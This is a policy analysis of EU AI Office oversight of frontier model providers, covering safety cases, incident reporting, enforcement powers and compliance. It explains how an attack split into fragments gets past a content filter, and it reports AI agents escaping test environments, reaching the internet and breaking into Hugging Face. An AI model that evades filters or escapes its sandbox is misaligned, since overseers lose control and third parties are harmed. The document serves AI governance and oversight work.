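The root cause analysis shows why the 98% figure was misleading. The filter blocked 98% of complete requests for an attack but flagged only 5% of the fragments. If the filter judged each fragment independently, an attack split into 40 fragments had about a 13% chance of passing without a flag (0.95^40). A group that tried ten times, opening a new account after each failure, had about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

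The AI Office still has a Model Report with the old figure. If the company last updated the report 60 days before learning of the breach, and the model is one of its most capable, the next routine update is due around day 122. If the company interprets "a reasonable amount of time" generously, the correction could arrive after the final incident report.

Measure 4.2 still bars the company from selling a model with unacceptable risks, but without an updated Model Report, the AI Office can't see how the company decided it was safe to continue.

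Officials could ask on day 5 for an interim Model Report due with the day 33 report, so the company would have four weeks to write it.

The deadline for the update may also depend on how the company repairs the flaw. A new filter arguably leaves the model's abilities, tendencies and tools unchanged, so the company can install it first and update the Model Report later. Retraining the model to refuse such fragments deliberately changes its tendencies, so the company may have to complete a full assessment and the update before releasing the safer version. That rule makes sense for new features, but during an attack it could delay the better repair. The company could restrict risky uses of the model in the meantime.

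### Safety cases with live indicators

In this example, the company learned from someone's injury that its argument had failed. Buhl and colleagues called for further research on when and how to update a safety case after deployment. One answer is a *dynamic safety case*, an idea associated with the 2024 paper *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. The company links claims in its safety case to measurements it keeps taking after release, and re-examines a claim when a linked measurement passes a limit.

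The imaginary company might have used indicators like these:

| Claim | Measurement | Sign that the claim is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks 98% of requests for attacks | A weekly sample of 100 harmful requests, which staff check by hand | The filter missed five or more |
| Customers use the model for short tasks | Share of sessions in which the model works alone for over 24 hours | More than 1% |
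| The model can't complete a long attack alone | Best result by any internal or outside tester | Success on a challenge above the tier's threshold |
| The company can stop attackers in time | Time from the first abuse to closure of the account | A median above 12 hours |

Good limits are hard to choose. If the filter really blocks 98% of harmful requests, it will miss two in an average sample. If the alarm is set at five misses, random variation alone will trigger it in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year. If the miss rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has only a 37% chance of going off in any one week, but an 84% chance of going off within four weeks. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who get one every month may stop taking the alarm seriously.

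The first indicator would also have missed the attack on the logistics company. Staff who look at single requests wouldn't recognise the fragments as harmful, so the fragments would never enter the sample. The AI provider can design indicators only for problems that somebody has thought of.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form that could help with this. The company fills one in for each specific doubt about a safety case, recording which claim the doubt affects, why it matters and who reviewed it. The company also records what event would trigger the problem, where in the system it would appear, how the company would detect and reduce it, and what risk would remain.

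A card for the filter might record the doubt that split-up requests could get past it, and say that the company would detect them by analyzing whole sessions. The remaining risk would be that attackers spread the fragments over several accounts. If the company had attached this card to its Model Report, the AI Office could have seen by day 5 that the company knew about the weakness, and asked what it had done about it. Measure 7.2 doesn't require the company to explain how it would notice that its argument had failed.

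Live indicators are most useful for risks with many small warning signs, such as attempted hacking or fraud. They help much less with risks like an engineered pandemic, where the first clear signal could be the catastrophe itself, so the company has to get its safety argument right before release.

### Different triggers for reports and updates

A company must report an incident when harm occurs, but it must update its Model Report when the argument in it no longer holds. If a university team proves that a filter is useless, the company must update the Model Report but doesn't have to file an incident report. If a fault in software built on the model kills someone, the company must file an incident report, but it may believe that its argument about systemic risk is still sound, so it could file the report without mentioning the Model Report.

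Giving both duties the same trigger would be worse. If that trigger were harm, a company could rely on a disproved argument until someone was hurt. If it were the argument's failure, a company could leave a death unreported as long as it still believed the argument.

A simpler solution is to have companies explain how an incident affects their Model Report. None of the nine items in an incident report covers whether the justification in the Model Report still holds. The Commission could fix most of this problem by adding a field to its template where the company names the affected claims or explains why there are none.

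### Near misses without reports

Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but the important ones should still reach the AI Office through updates to the Model Report. This arrangement is weak because the company decides which near misses are important. Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide "how, when, and what to report" after AI breakouts.

The same difficulty arises when it is unclear whether an event was a near miss or a serious incident. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the "RubyGems" incident and was in contact with OpenAI, which had not filed a formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Informal contact is better than nothing,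 but it has no fixed contents or deadlines, so the AI Office has to know which questions to ask.

Companies could include near-miss totals in their six-monthly updates instead of reporting each near miss. For example, a company might report that its agents tried to leave their test environment 12 times in 40,000 runs in one period and 45 times in 50,000 runs in the next. Nobody could tell from a single attempt that the rate had tripled, from 0.03% to 0.09%.

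### Penalties and lawsuits after a candid report

An honest root cause analysis can harm the company that writes it. If the imaginary company admits that it knew about split-up requests before release, the AI Office can compare this admission with the Model Report and conclude that the company concealed a weakness. A victim who obtained the analysis might also use it in court.

For a company that reports an incident, lawsuits are probably a smaller worry than fines, because the company doesn't have to send its report to the victim and the AI Office must keep the report confidential. But a company that stays silent can still be fined. The victim, an outside evaluator or a journalist may reveal the incident anyway, and the Commission can then formally demand information. According to Mondaq, companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

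There is little experience to show whether this is enough to keep companies honest. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Researchers had proposed systems with conflicting designs and goals, but no one had comprehensively analysed when each design was appropriate. The AI Office could encourage companies to be honest by announcing that it will be more lenient with those that find, report and correct their own mistakes than with those that knowingly leave false claims in their Model Reports.

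## What can the AI Office do with the documents, and do providers comply?

An offer of leniency has little effect unless the AI Office can also punish companies that hide their mistakes. Since 2 August 2026, it has had powers ranging from informal talks to fines and the withdrawal of a model. The Act gives most of these powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

### The powers, from mildest to most severe

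| Step | What the provider has to do | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Explain its practices to the AI Office | At any time |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Supply documents and answers | When the Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Give access to the model | When the answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
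| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Change its practices, add protections, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent infringement |

The European Commission calls dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The AI Office has held these dialogues since the duties began in August 2025. A signatory that submits a weak Model Report should therefore expect questions before a formal letter.

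A request for information can cover much more than the documents that signatories already send. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For example, it could demand a company's annual assessment of its own Framework, or the risk policy of a company that never signed the Code. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

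In an evaluation, officials or outside experts test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to ask for the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on. They can ask for the same access as the provider's employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that the provider can't obstruct the tests by slowing them down. It can also make the provider switch off logging, because the provider could otherwise see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

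The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which covers corrective measures, shows that the Commission may ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the text doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can demand better protections against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If a company neglected its risk assessment and nobody had evaluated its model, the Commission could fine the company, or restrict the model if necessary and appropriate, but it isn't clear that it could order the company to do the assessment properly. It could request the missing information as a partial remedy.

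A provider can also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission may reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster, through interim measures such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests an infringement. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the two articles on which the regulation is based authorise rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and neither mentions interim measures.

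### How much a fine could hurt

Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could be fined €15 million, or half a year's sales. A large company that expects to earn more than €600 million from an early release might decide to risk the fine, but it would find a ban on selling the model much harder to accept.

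According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a company that refuses to answer a request or to open its model to evaluators faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. The Commission must consider commitments under a code of practice when it sets the fine, which could lower it for a signatory that has made a serious effort.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

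### Models released before August 2025

Providers have more time to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The deadline for these models is 2 August 2027 under Article 111(3), the rule cited in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for them.

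The rule applies to each model separately, so a company can't use an old model to delay its duties for a new one. If a company released one model in June 2025 and another in October 2025, the AI Office can already demand evidence of how it assessed the second. The Office may never see a Model Report for the first if the company retires that model before August 2027.

### The first requests for information

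The Commission used its formal powers for the first time within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because the requests were already in the news on 26 August. That day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on requests the Commission had sent that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) also reported them. Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

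The safety and security questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also sent guidance on how companies should arrange outside evaluations. A signatory could answer much of this from its Model Report, which must describe its security and the access that testers had. Virkkunen didn't mention capability forecasts or the justification for releasing a model, so these first questions seem to have been more about whether companies have certain protections than about whether their arguments are sound.

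A second set of questions concerned copyright and training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed more than 30 recipients across the two subjects. In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that is probably the total for both sets.

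At first the Commission refused to name the recipients, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She had said in August that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Whether a company received a request therefore doesn't show whether it has followed the rules.

### Does a company have to answer a "simple" request?

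Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They risk a fine only if they choose to answer and the answer is wrong. The AI Office has to issue a decision to force an answer.

The Act makes no such distinction for models. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. A provider of a general-purpose model therefore has to answer a request, whatever the letter is called.

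The Commission's public statements mostly fit this reading. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), based on an interview with Virkkunen, describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Regnier as calling them "semplici richieste di informazioni" (simple requests for information). He was explaining why the Commission wouldn't name the companies, so he probably meant that the requests weren't accusations.

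Euractiv reports that if a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission could send a second, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too. The second request seems a sensible precaution, because Article 91 requires the Commission to warn companies about fines for false or incomplete answers, but not about fines for failing to answer.

### What followed by December

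In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely on what companies told it. In November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents.

As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine for any model provider. Four months is a short time for a case that requires preliminary findings and a right of reply. But Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI predicted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". SaferAI had joined others in urging the Commission to use its powers early.

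The Commission also faces American pressure not to fine US companies. When it announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most of the providers with the strongest models are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably bring a similar response.

### What compliance studies have found

No public study can show whether providers comply with Article 55. Researchers have instead compared companies' published documents with the Code.

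In an Oxford study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched the safety policies, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching each safety measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This is good evidence that the drafters didn't invent most of the requirements, which weakens the complaint that the Code requires something unheard of. It is poor evidence of compliance, and Stelling and colleagues didn't claim that it showed compliance. If five of 12 companies have a relevant passage, the other seven may have none. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without meeting it. A company might write that it "works with external experts", while the Code requires it to state how long those experts had and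 which versions of the model they could use.

The Future of Life Institute was more critical in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. It graded eight companies with the help of independent reviewers and compared their practices with standards that included the final Code. It concluded that many companies partly followed these standards, but without the rigour, measurability or transparency that the Code envisages. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns whether companies address a subject at all rather than how well they do it.

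The Commission's own 2026 assessment is more favourable: most of the relevant providers, it reports, have signed the Code and are implementing it. This is some evidence of compliance, because officials have seen documents that outside researchers haven't. But the Commission made the statement before enforcement began, without giving figures or naming companies.

### What outsiders can't see

Full Frameworks and Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to judge companies by their published policies, which can mislead. A company with no published threshold for cyberattacks may have a detailed one in the Framework it sent to the AI Office, and another may have an excellent published policy that its staff ignore. OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face breach that it had never monitored the model behind most of the attack. Outsiders could not have learned this by comparing OpenAI's policy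 with the Code.

Companies must publish a summary of their training data, so anyone can check whether they have produced one. Euractiv reported in August that many had supplied little information or none, a year after the duty began. Companies may take their safety documents more seriously, since these concern graver risks and a specialist office reads them. But Model Reports are confidential, so if some companies have also sent in thin ones, only the AI Office would know.

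Researchers could learn more if the AI Office published anonymous totals, such as how many Model Reports it had received, how many arrived late, and how many included a report from an independent evaluator. Because there are so few frontier companies, it would have to leave out details that identify one of them, but a figure such as "four of 11 reports arrived late" would reveal very little about any one company.

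### Can the AI Office review what it receives?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Whether that is enough depends on their workload. Suppose 18 of them review documents, and ten companies each send four Model Reports or updates a year. If each official works 220 days a year, the unit can spend 99 days of staff time on each document, which is plenty to read it closely, question the company and repeat a few tests.

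The unit's 18 officials are too few to redo a company's work. Timing skilled people on 50 very long tasks would take 24,000 hours, which would occupy all 18 for about nine months. One serious investigation could also take up most of the unit, and several companies had incidents in the summer of 2026 alone.

The AI Office may be shorter of expertise than of time. TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that the models are now so advanced that assessing them is increasingly difficult and takes great skill. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Office can also draw on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents.

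The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators directly and choose others from a standing list. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This condition is difficult to apply in a small field where people learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them. Applying it strictly may exclude some of the best evaluators, while applying it leniently could let a company's recent contractor judge a rival or the company itself.

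Some problems won't show up in any document, so the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An employee could, for example, tell the AI Office that a monitoring system described in the Model Report was never switched on, which officials could not learn from reading the report.

The AI Office can probably find weak arguments in the documents, but it will often have to take the underlying test results on trust. It could use its staff best by checking a few claims in depth, without telling providers in advance which ones. If a company makes 50 factual claims in a report and five are false, officials who check ten at random have about a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. Companies that expect such checks therefore have a reason to make every claim accurate.

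### Does the paperwork reduce risk?

Critics of the Code can point to OpenAI. On 26 May 2026, its staff noticed that models under test had reached the open internet. Two days later, the company published its explanation of how its practices fit the Code. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face despite that document and anything OpenAI had sent to the AI Office.

Companies pay people to write these documents, and the work also takes time away from testing, because the employees who can explain a model's dangerous capabilities are often the ones who test for them. A company may also start to prefer protections that are easy to describe over ones that work better. If officials never question a report, the company has lost testing time, and possibly weakened its protections, for no benefit.

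When a company puts a claim in writing, officials can check it later. Suppose a company writes that its agents break out of the test environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs. Six months later, officials find in the logs that agents broke out in 900 of 200,000 runs, or 4.5 in 1,000. They can now ask why the estimate was wrong and whether the company knew. Without the written estimate, the company could say that it had always expected some escapes and considered the number acceptable.

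The fines strengthen this reply, though perhaps not automatically. Article 101 penalises misleading information in the same point as failure to answer an Article 91 request, so a company might argue that the point doesn't cover a Model Report it sent only because it had signed the Code. The AI Office could remove this doubt by formally requesting the report's most important claims again, so that the company has to stand by them or correct them.

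Even the OpenAI example partly supports the reply. The company's framework mainly covers models it has released, while an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A careful reader could have noticed in June that the framework contained little about internal tests and asked what protections OpenAI used in them, but the AI Office didn't yet have the power to demand an answer.
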